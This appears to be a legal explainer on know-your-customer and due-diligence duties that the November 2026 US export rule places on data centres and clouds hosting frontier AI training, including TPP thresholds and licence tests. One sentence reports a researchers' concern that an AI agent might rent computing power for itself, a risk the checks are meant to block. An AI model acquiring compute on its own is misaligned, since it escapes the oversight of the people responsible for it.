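# Know-your-customer and due-diligence duties for data centres and clouds that host frontier AI training

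## Who is in the chain between a chip maker and a frontier training run

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties for data centres and cloud companies require finding out who is using large groups of artificial-intelligence chips, who owns or controls those users, and what they do with the computing power. The duties apply to chip sellers, data-centre operators and the companies that rent out the machines. Their main source is United States export law, which applies to American chip technology even when it is abroad. A data-centre company in Malaysia can therefore have these duties because of the hardware it houses, even if it had no part in importing that hardware.

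The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), hereafter the November 2026 rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It controls remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre without taking possession of them, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Earlier accounts of the law are outdated on both points.

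The customers who matter most are those training frontier models, which are highly capable general-purpose systems that could have dangerous abilities. The computing power used for training has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Few developers can afford to build and maintain facilities large enough for frontier training, so most rent, and several companies may stand between a chip's designer and the people who use the finished model.

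### The links and what each can see

A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD does not usually make its own processors. A foundry fabricates the silicon, and another firm packages and tests it. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packaging and testing firms additional checking procedures. These firms matter here because a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips may design its own and have a foreign foundry make them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists this route alongside renting and diversion through third countries.

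A server maker then mounts the chips in machines, often eight to a server or 72 to a rack. The exporter, which sends the machines abroad, may be the server maker, a distributor, or a cloud company supplying its own foreign site. The machines' owner may be a different company from the operator, which runs the data centre. A cloud provider sells computing time on its machines over a network, and a reseller buys such time in bulk and sells it on. The tenant rents computing power, or space for its own servers, and trains the model. The last party in the chain is whoever uses that model, perhaps a client of the tenant that never logs on to the data centre.

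One company often has several of these roles. Egan and Heim name the chip maker Nvidia among the leading providers of computing power, alongside Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A large cloud company may own the chips, run the building and serve the tenant itself. Checking is harder when the roles belong to separate companies in different countries. The table gives the usual position of each role, though a contract can let a company see more.

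| Link | What it sees at first hand | What it must learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its direct buyers and their volumes | Where the chips go after the server maker sells them |
| Server maker or exporter | The buyer, the delivery address, the configuration | Who will rent the machines |
| Owner of the chips | Its lease or hosting contract | Any sub-letting by the lessee |
| Operator renting out space | Racks, power draw, people entering the building | What the tenant's servers compute, and for whom |
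| Cloud provider | The account holder, the type of chips, the hours of use | Who stands behind the account, and the purpose |
| Reseller | Its own customers and the time they buy | Whether those customers act for someone else |
| Tenant | Its own workload and clients | What clients do with the trained model |
| User of the model | The model's output | Most of what lies upstream |

Of the companies in the chain, the cloud provider can best measure how much computation a customer buys, because it bills by the hour for each chip. The customer's order normally also specifies how the chips connect to one another. It is harder for the provider to tell what the computation is for. Egan and Heim point out that training a model and running a finished one both take intensive computing power, so it is not always clear which a customer is doing. They add that some providers sell "confidential" computing,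 which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data. A provider can ask customers to state their intended use, but it will struggle to verify what they say. It can, however, cut a customer off at any moment, whereas a chip seller cannot take back a chip it has shipped.

Each company knows its immediate customer and relies on that customer's word for most information about those further along the chain. BIS responded in November 2026 by requiring chip sellers to collect evidence of the data centre's own customer checks. According to National Law Review, the seller must know its customer's customers. The new control also covers computing power that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary such as a reseller, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

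### The working vocabulary

BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The EAR cover an *export* from the United States, a *reexport* from one foreign country to another, and a *transfer (in-country)*, which is a change of user or use inside one foreign country and can bring a chip under a new restriction even if the chip is not moved.

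An invented order illustrates the other terms. An American server maker receives an order for two hundred advanced servers from a Malaysian-owned company that runs a data centre in Johor. The seller needs a *licence*, BIS's permission for the transaction, because BIS has required one since November 2026 for such goods going to Malaysia. A freight forwarder in Singapore will receive the servers, but the *end user* is the Johor company, which will install and run them. The *end use* is what the servers are for. BIS treats training a language model differently from ranking products for an online shop, even on the same machines.

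The Johor company plans to rent most of the servers to one tenant. If the tenant were a Shanghai firm, it would come from a *restricted country*, meaning Macau or a destination in the EAR's Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, Russia and Iran, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for export-control purposes. Malaysia is not a restricted country, although chips bound for it now need a licence.

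Suppose instead that the tenant is a Singapore company. BIS considers both where the tenant is registered and who its *ultimate parent* is, meaning the company at the top of the chain of ownership. If that parent has its headquarters in Shanghai, the Singapore subsidiary counts as restricted.

The seller's liability often depends on *knowledge*, which the EAR define more broadly than everyday speech does. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from wilful avoidance of facts. If a sales manager hears about the Shanghai parent and tells staff to stop asking, the company still has knowledge in the legal sense. A *red flag* is a circumstance that suggests a prohibited use or user, and the seller must resolve it before going ahead. The Johor company's refusal to name its tenants would be a red flag.

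### How renting stayed outside the controls

In a colocation data centre, the operator supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider owns the servers and customers use them over a network. A colocation tenant may itself be an IaaS provider with hundreds of customers, so the building's operator may not know whose programs run there.

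Renting servers can give a model developer much the same result as buying them, but export law treated the two differently because the controls followed the hardware. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that before November 2026, a seller already needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. A Chinese group that wanted to buy servers and place them in a Malaysian colocation hall therefore ran into the licence requirement, but it could rent time on identical servers in the next hall without triggering that requirement, because nobody was shipping the chips to the group.

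BIS's own advice supported that distinction. BIS (2009) told a company that had asked about grid and cloud computing that supplying computing capacity to customers who wanted to store data or run programs was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." DeButts (2014) noted that the service stayed outside the rules only as long as the provider did not itself export controlled software or technology. BIS returned to the 2009 position in a later opinion on an online storefront whose customers used software in the cloud without downloading it. The advice dates from a time when the typical cloud customer stored files or ran a business application, and it was not written with clusters of thousands of AI chips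 in mind.

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented, and many in the industry assumed it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. Those import figures are an imperfect measure of renting, since some of the chips were probably smuggled onward. But A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also describes companies from restricted countries renting capacity in South-East Asia.

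BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered this business where a restricted company was the main user of the data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale note that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which has not become law. The two positions can both be true, because BIS's reading of the 2023 rule concerns the original shipment of the chips and the bill concerned the rental service. Even so, by asking for the new power, BIS gave companies good reason to think it did not already have it.

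### Where the checks come from

KYC began in banking. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act, American financial institutions must identify their customers and the people who ultimately own or control them, assess the risk each customer poses, examine riskier customers more closely, keep monitoring, and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim used this as their model for computing. They recount that from 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion, as customers split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. A developer could do something similar by dividing a large project among several cloud providers.

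The comparison with banks is also imperfect because a cloud provider usually cannot see what a computation is for, whereas a bank can see where a payment goes.

KYC serves two aims, which call for scrutiny of different customers. The first is to enforce export controls, so the main questions are about a customer's nationality and ownership. According to BIS's press release, BIS (2026), the November 2026 rule is meant to prevent circumvention of existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on licensed chip sales to China had the same aim. It requires the recipient to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

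The second aim is to help governments see dangerous AI development, whoever is doing it. Egan and Heim proposed that checks begin at roughly the amount of computation then used to train the largest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2023, that threshold would have covered only a handful of projects. Providers would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, and officials would learn early who was working at the frontier. Egan and Heim also raised the possibility that an AI agent could try to rent computing power for itself, which checking that the customer is a real legal entity might prevent. They accepted that small specialised models, including some that raise concerns about biochemical weapons, would fall below any sensible threshold.

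An American start-up with no foreign owners that was training the largest model yet would matter a great deal under the second aim but hardly at all under the first. The November 2026 rule serves the first aim. National Law Review notes that the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States.

### Turning points

- **October 2022:** BIS imposed broad controls on advanced chips for China, which it tightened a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
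- **2023:** Egan and Heim proposed a KYC scheme for companies that rent out computing power on the scale of frontier training.
- **January 2024:** The Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have made US IaaS providers verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs.
- **Autumn 2024:** BIS opened its validated end user (VEU) programme to data centres, so that an operator with advance approval could receive chips without a licence for each shipment.
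- **January 2025:** BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, set out worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with compliance due from 15 May.
- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports, warned that supplying IaaS providers to train models for companies from arms-embargoed countries was a red flag.
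- **November 2026:** BIS brought large-scale remote access by restricted-country companies under licence, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

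## Working out which legal duties apply to a facility

Whether a shipment of chips or a rental contract needs a US licence now depends on who gets the computing power, how much they get and where the data centre is. BIS kept these tests separate in its November 2026 rule, so a facility can pass all but one and still need a licence. A compliance officer therefore has to check every test, and check them all again when the customers change.

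| Question | Consequence if yes | Where to look in the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Does a restricted-country company get access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP? | Licence, unless the computing serves a commercial recommender system | §744.24 |
| Is such a company the buyer, or the user of more than 50 percent of the capacity? | Licence | §744.23 |
| Is the site in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil? | Licence, or monthly reports if the recipient is US-headquartered | §742.6 and §743.10 |
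| Is the site in the United Arab Emirates? | Licence, unless only preapproved entities take part | Country requirement in the November 2026 rule |

The rule uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary, but the hardware is the same.

### Whether the hardware counts

The EAR classify goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which the manufacturer can normally supply. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access control covers advanced chips under ECCN 3A090, computers containing them under 4A090, and related products whose code ends in ".z". That suffix marks goods that belong mainly to another category, such as encryption equipment, but have controlled computing performance. The control also covers associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits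 beside an AI chip, although that memory has its own entry under 3A090.

Buying a server from a foreign assembler seldom takes it outside the EAR. A foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content can ordinarily fall outside the EAR under the *de minimis* provisions. But according to Morrison Foerster, a company reexporting or transferring these items cannot rely on those provisions when there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which brings some foreign-made chips under the EAR because of the American technology used to produce them. A Malaysian operator that bought its servers in Taiwan should therefore start by assuming that the EAR apply.

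### Who gets the computing power

The new control in §744.24 applies when a company exports, reexports or transfers covered hardware with knowledge that it is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Several hundred top-end AI chips can supply that much. BIS counts "direct or indirect access" and adds up the capacity of linked data centres.

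If the two hundred servers ordered by the Johor company hold eight chips each, and a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai group will rent most of them, the tenant will very probably be over the threshold. An American seller that knows this needs a licence because of the tenant, in addition to the licence it needs because the servers are going to Malaysia. Moving the project to a country that doesn't itself trigger a licence requirement, such as Japan, would remove only the requirement based on destination.

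The words "to or for" extend the control to arrangements in which no restricted-country company ever logs on. For example, the tenant might be an independent Singapore developer with a contract to train a model for the Shanghai group. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the control covers customers that train or provide models for restricted-country companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives much the same account. Training a model under such a contract is an easy case. It is harder to know how much of a general chatbot service a provider should attribute to its Chinese business customers, and a provider with many such customers has to calculate that share.

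What the customer does with the machines also matters little, because the licence test depends on the amount of access. BIS's summary of the rule refers to stopping restricted-country companies from training advanced models, but its longer explanation covers computing power that can be used for "training or running" them. A Chinese bank that rents a cluster to run a customer-service model is therefore over the limit if the cluster is big enough.

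Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of restricted countries at 22. Those Katten names include Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua, so an operator in Bangkok that screens only for Chinese owners could miss a tenant from neighbouring Cambodia.

The rule has a drafting problem, because its licence requirement covers fewer kinds of ownership than its duty to check customers. The licence requirement depends on where a company, or its ultimate parent *company*, has its headquarters. The duty to check customers extends to "any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons" in a restricted country. A Singapore firm that is managed and headquartered there, but owned outright by an individual in Beijing, has no parent company. It therefore seems to fall outside the licence requirement as BIS describes it, yet the operator must still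 find out about the owner. Jones Day describes the licence requirement more broadly, as covering entities that restricted-country individuals own or control, and even entities merely located in a restricted country. BIS's own wording deserves more weight than a summary of it. Still, a seller who finds an owner in Beijing has reason to ask where the company is really run from, and would be wise to ask BIS whether a licence is needed before shipping.

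Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them. A tenant could be under the threshold at each of three linked sites but over it when the operator adds them up. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted-country customers from the rest.

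### When a restricted-country company is the buyer or main user

The headquarters test for buyers is older than the November 2026 rule. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on companies headquartered in restricted countries. BIS also reads §744.23 as extending the licence requirement to a data centre where such a company uses more than 50 percent of the capacity.

This test measures a share of the site, while §744.24 measures a quantity, so they can apply to different facilities. A hall with 300 chips may never reach 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, but it meets the 50 percent test if a Chinese tenant takes three-quarters of it. At a very large campus, the same tenant might use 5 percent of the capacity and be far over the quantity threshold. An operator needs both figures for each restricted-country customer, and it needs to recalculate the share when other customers leave, since a tenant's percentage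 can rise even if it rents nothing more.

### Where the data centre is

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the destination alone creates a licence requirement. BIS chose these countries because it sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The requirement covers shipments to these countries and transfers within them, so one Singapore company may need a licence to sell a used server to another. The Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules.

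These five joined a list of countries for which exporters already needed a licence for this hardware. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts roughly 40 countries on that earlier list, so a seller needs to check the destination against those as well as the five additions.

The five-country requirement does not apply if the consignee (the final recipient of the goods) or the end user has its headquarters in the United States, or has an ultimate parent based there, provided that someone files the reports. In Johor, a Malaysian-owned operator therefore needs its supplier to hold a licence for every covered shipment, while the local subsidiary of an American cloud company can receive identical servers without one. In a colocation hall, the consignee or end user may be the tenant, so an American tenant that buys servers and runs them in a Malaysian-owned hall would seem to qualify for the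 exclusion. A careful supplier would still want the contract to show that the tenant, not the landlord, controls the machines.

Law firms disagree about who files the monthly reports under §743.10. Morrison Foerster assign them to the exporter, reexporter or transferor, while Katten assign them to the US-headquartered recipient. The sender would otherwise have needed the licence, so it has the most to lose from a missing report and should either file or obtain proof that the recipient has done so.

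The exclusion removes only the destination requirement. Other export controls still apply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If the American cloud company's Johor subsidiary plans to rent more than the threshold amount to a Shanghai firm, a seller that knows of the plan needs a licence under §744.24, just as it would if the operator were Malaysian.

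The exception for the United Arab Emirates covers a transaction only if every party is preapproved. Advance approval has become less useful elsewhere, because BIS removed the validated-end-user authorisation for data centres when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Operators that had planned to rely on that authorisation now have to consider ordinary licences.

### Who is responsible, and when a change of use counts

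At the time of sale, whoever exports the hardware, reexports it or transfers it within a country needs the licence. After delivery, responsibility moves to people who may not have been involved in the sale.

The duty arises from a *transfer (in-country)*, which includes a change in an item's use. Suppose an operator in Osaka installs a thousand chips in 2025 for a Korean games company. In 2027 the games company leaves and the operator rents the same machines to a Shanghai group. Nobody has moved or sold the chips, but they now have a restricted use, and BIS requires a licence from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the hardware's holder was a party to the original transaction, so an operator that bought second-hand servers from a bankrupt competitor has the same duty as one that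 ordered them from California.

Other changes can have the same effect as a new tenant. An existing Chinese customer may start below the threshold and grow past it. A linked site may come into service, so that two amounts previously counted separately now count together. A takeover presumably counts too. If a Shanghai group buys the Korean games company, the operator has the same tenant and contract but now serves a restricted-country company. None of these changes involves a customs check, so the operator will notice them only if it keeps its customer records up to date.

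BIS's phrase lists three possible applicants without ranking them. This makes no difference when one company owns the chips, runs the building and signs the rental contract, but it matters a good deal in colocation, where the tenant decides who may use the servers. A landlord can fairly argue that it transfers nothing when its tenant takes on a new customer. WilmerHale describe the post-export duties as falling on companies that *possess* the hardware, which would support the landlord's argument. However, BIS explicitly names the data centre's operator. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise companies to settle who is responsible for licensing and reporting, and note that existing contracts may not give them the information they need. Until BIS clarifies who must apply, a colocation operator is safer with a contract that requires the tenant to disclose restricted-country users and obtain the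 licence, and that lets the operator cut the power if the tenant does not.

### What the seller must ask, keep and tell

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, but BIS has made it difficult for sellers to avoid the requirement by staying ignorant. According to National Law Review, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge should obtain and keep records of the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether restricted-country persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

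Some data centres will refuse to answer, perhaps because their contracts with tenants are confidential. According to Katten, the seller is then "presumed to know of a prohibited end use." National Law Review describes the refusal as a red flag that the seller must resolve before proceeding. The two accounts are consistent if the presumption lasts only until the seller resolves the red flag. The seller could then try to resolve it another way, such as by getting the information directly from the tenant. It cannot note the refusal, accept the data centre's general assurances and ship. The same treatment applies to a data centre that is willing to answer but does not know, so an operator with poor records can lose its supply of chips even if it has no restricted customers.

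For shipments that go ahead without a licence, the seller must also give the recipient written notice. According to Jones Day, the notice must say that using the items to provide more than the threshold amount to restricted-country entities will require a licence, and that the party using or transferring them for that purpose must obtain it. The notice must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance. Years later, an operator that kept the notice on file would struggle to claim it had never heard of the restriction.

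BIS can also require a licence for specified items, regardless of what the company knows, by informing it that they present an unacceptable risk of reaching a prohibited data-centre use. Export lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the regulations. A company can receive one even if it ran every check properly, because BIS may have intelligence that no commercial search would find. The compliance officer's job is then to make sure the letter reaches sales and logistics staff before the next shipment leaves.

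### The exception for recommender systems

BIS's new licence requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks run on AI chips to decide what to show people. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney describe them as systems used mainly to filter and suggest products, services or content based on past purchases, search history and demographics. They add that anyone relying on the exception must report its use to BIS. A Chinese retailer with large overseas sales can therefore rent a cluster of any size in Osaka to rank its products.

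The preamble gives inconsistent reasons for the control and its exception. BIS justifies the control by the hardware's capability, saying that it keeps restricted-country companies away from computing at a level that "can be used for training or running" advanced models. But it justifies the exception by the customer's actual use, saying that recommender functions do not pose the same threat. A retailer that uses the chips to rank products during the day could use the same chips to train a language model at night, and the operator may have no way of telling.

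The wording of the exception also leaves practical doubts. BIS states in its summary that the licence requirement "will not apply" to recommender systems, but does not mention there the reporting condition that Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney describe. Someone who read only the summary would miss the duty to report. Morrison Foerster also ask how the exception interacts with the deadline for existing customers. An operator whose Chinese customer runs only recommender systems has a good argument that the deadline does not apply, since it would be odd to require a licence by February for a service that needs none. That argument depends on the strength of the evidence about what the customer runs. And since BIS presents the exception as part of the new control, an operator should not assume that it also applies to the 50 percent test or the five-country requirement.

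### Licences and deadlines

BIS will review applications under §744.24 case by case, without the presumption of approval or denial that it often announces elsewhere in the EAR, so applicants have no such guide to the likely outcome. The KYC condition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chip sales to China, gives some indication of what BIS might ask for in return for approval. An operator that can already show good customer records is likely to have an easier time than one that promises to start keeping them.

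| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| About 19 December 2026 | Qualifying shipments already on their way on 19 November must be complete to benefit from the old rules |
| 18 or 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| About 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving restricted-country companies above the threshold must have a licence in order to continue |

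Some press reports have said that the whole rule starts after 90 days. That is wrong. The 90 days apply only to existing services, and everything else has been binding since 19 November. Nor does the comment period postpone anything, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress. (The two dates for comments come from the law firms. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January, the sixtieth day after publication, and others give the 19th, probably because the 18th is a federal holiday. Filing by the 18th avoids the question.)

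The 90-day provision is brief and leaves a lot unclear. According to BIS, a data centre that was providing a significant volume of computing power to restricted-country companies before publication must "obtain" a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies in early February and is still waiting on the 17th has not met that requirement. The penalty is also unusual. Export violations normally lead to fines or prosecution, but "future export restrictions" sounds like a threat to cut the data centre off from new chips. BIS may intend both kinds of penalty.

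Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also note that it is unclear which arrangements qualify. Read literally, the provision covers a data centre that was already providing the computing power before 19 November, so it would not cover a contract signed in October for servers that arrive in January. It is less clear whether it covers an existing customer who doubles its order in December. The window also appears to cover only continued service. A seller who knows about the Chinese tenant and ships more covered chips to the same data centre in December is making a new export to a data centre with a restricted use and needs a licence at once.

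Under the new rule, an operator with a majority-Chinese site must apply to BIS for permission to continue or stop the service. If BIS is right that its 2023 rule already covered such sites, the application is also a written account of past conduct that BIS may regard as a violation. These operators need legal advice on the old deployment before they file anything about the new one.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

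BIS calls the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls". The licence requirement for sales to a Shanghai company was meant to deny it computing power, which it could get just as well by renting as by buying.

This is hard to fault as policy, but it is less secure as law because BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns exports, reexports and transfers of *items*. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be claiming wider authority under the Act, since the rule extends from the export of chips to a service that foreign companies provide with them. The firm contrasts the rule with BIS's 2009 advice on cloud computing.

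The strength of the objection depends on which part of the rule a company is challenging. An American firm that ships new servers to Johor is plainly exporting them. BIS has long restricted exports based on what the buyer will do with the goods, and whether the buyer will rent them to a Shanghai group is a question of the same kind. The old advice does not contradict this, because it covered only the relation between the provider and its user, not the original shipment. BIS has a weaker case for regulating the Osaka operator, whose chips were lawfully installed years ago and have not moved. To require a licence there, BIS has to treat signing a rental contract as a transfer of the chips. The definition supports this reading, since a change of end use within a country can count as a transfer. But the duty is triggered by the sale of computing capacity, a service BIS used to say it did not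 regulate.

The Remote Access Security Act complicates BIS's claim that it already has the authority it needs under the 2018 Act. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Lawler, 2026) proposed attaching its text to a larger bill, and on 18 November WilmerHale still described it as a proposal. A challenger would cite BIS's lobbying for the bill and the fact that Congress, according to WilmerHale, has described it as an expansion of authority. BIS could answer that legislatures often write down powers an agency already has in order to settle doubts about them, and that a bill that never became law is poor evidence of what the 2018 Act means. That answer is less convincing because BIS spent years telling cloud companies the opposite about its powers.

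BIS's claim that the ban on renting to Chinese companies has existed since 2023 has the least support. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban went unnoticed for that long, and notes that when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such rentals. Companies that read those statements and signed contracts with Chinese tenants have a strong complaint about fairness, even if a court accepted BIS's reading of "for an entity".

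In its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale take this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. BIS officials will decide licence applications and answer questions about the drafting, although by the agency's own account it did not write the text.

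None of this gives an operator a reason to delay compliance, because the rule binds companies while they dispute it. If a company loses its supply of chips, a favourable judgment two years later will do little to repair the damage.

### What the rule leaves uncovered

A Shanghai company can still rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia without triggering §744.24. BIS's wording is slightly confusing because the preamble refers in one place to "overseas data centers" and in another to data centres "wherever located". Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reads the control as applying to operators outside the United States, and the structure of the rule supports that reading. The licence requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. An American supplier delivering servers to an American data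 centre does none of these things, and neither does the data centre when it rents them out.

The gap exists because the control on remote access was built from rules about moving goods. The Remote Access Security Act, at least as Lawler worded it, would not have the same limit. Its definition covers a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction, which includes a chip in Virginia. American investigators can still easily reach a provider that rents out chips inside the United States, and sanctions and other restrictions on particular customers still apply there.

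A restricted-country company can also still rent smaller amounts of computing capacity abroad. It can stay under 12,000,000 aggregate TPP and under half of the site's capacity at one operator, then do the same at a second, unconnected operator. Unless the sites are linked, neither operator has a duty to add the other's figures to its own, and neither would have any means of getting them.

Finally, BIS no longer has a specific control on the weights of advanced models, the numbers that a training run produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a classification for them, 4E091, but Holland & Knight report that BIS removed it along with the rest of that rule. A foreign company that lawfully trains a model on rented chips in Virginia therefore doesn't need a licence under that classification to take the weights home.

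## Measuring how much computing power a customer receives

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, but BIS set the §744.24 threshold in total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. To compare a customer's computing power with the threshold, an operator has to convert each rental into TPP and add up the results.

### From a data sheet to TPP

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total, a step that engineers call a multiply-accumulate. National Law Review give the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, times the bit length of the operation:

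TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A data sheet's figure for operations per second already includes this doubling, so the operator only has to multiply that figure by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Most AI chips run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the result is usually about the same at either length.

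Nvidia lists the H100, its leading chip of 2023, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that figure by the bit length, 8, gives 15,832 TPP. The chip performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 16 gives the same TPP. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 36,000 TPP.

The technical notes to ECCN 3A090 require the ordinary, "dense" figure for a chip's performance. Nvidia's data sheets often give prominence to a figure for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, and that figure is twice as high. An operator who used the sparse figure would credit each H100 with nearly 32,000 TPP and conclude that about 380 of them crossed the threshold, when the true number is 758.

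BIS does not translate 12,000,000 aggregate TPP into hardware, so National Law Review made their own estimates:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips (95 eight-chip servers) |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
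| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

In the last row, three GB300 racks at 3,888,000 TPP each total about 11.7 million, just under the threshold. But Nvidia has advertised the GB300 rack at about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 million trillion operations per second) of dense 4-bit computation, or about 4.4 million TPP, which would put three racks over the threshold. The technical notes call for the highest value the manufacturer claims, so an operator this close to the threshold should use the data sheet for the exact product and keep a copy.

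### What the threshold means for training

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a maximum rate, like the top speed of a car. The size of a training run is a total, like the distance travelled, and developers state it as the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Converting TPP into a total requires assumptions about how long the run lasts and how close the chips come to their maximum speed.

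Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they achieve 40 percent of this peak, or 3 × 10^17. At that rate, a customer at the threshold can carry out roughly 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Training at 8 bits could nearly double the total if the chips achieved the same share of their peak.

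The research institute Epoch AI estimates how much computation was used to train well-known models. The table compares Epoch's approximate figures with the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Training run or legal line | Operations | Compared with 90 days at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | about one-eighth |
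| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 9 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | 16 times |
| 2023 executive order | 1 × 10^26 | 43 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | over 200 times |

A customer computing at the rate set by BIS's threshold would need more than ten years to reach the executive order's figure, so the threshold covers customers whose training runs are far below the frontier.

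A customer just under the 12,000,000 threshold can still do substantial training runs, however. DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3, the model behind much of the Chinese company's reputation in early 2025, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower links between chips. A Chinese developer could rent 750 of these chips and repeat the run in about five months without crossing the threshold. That estimate excludes the experiments beforehand, and V3 is now an old model.

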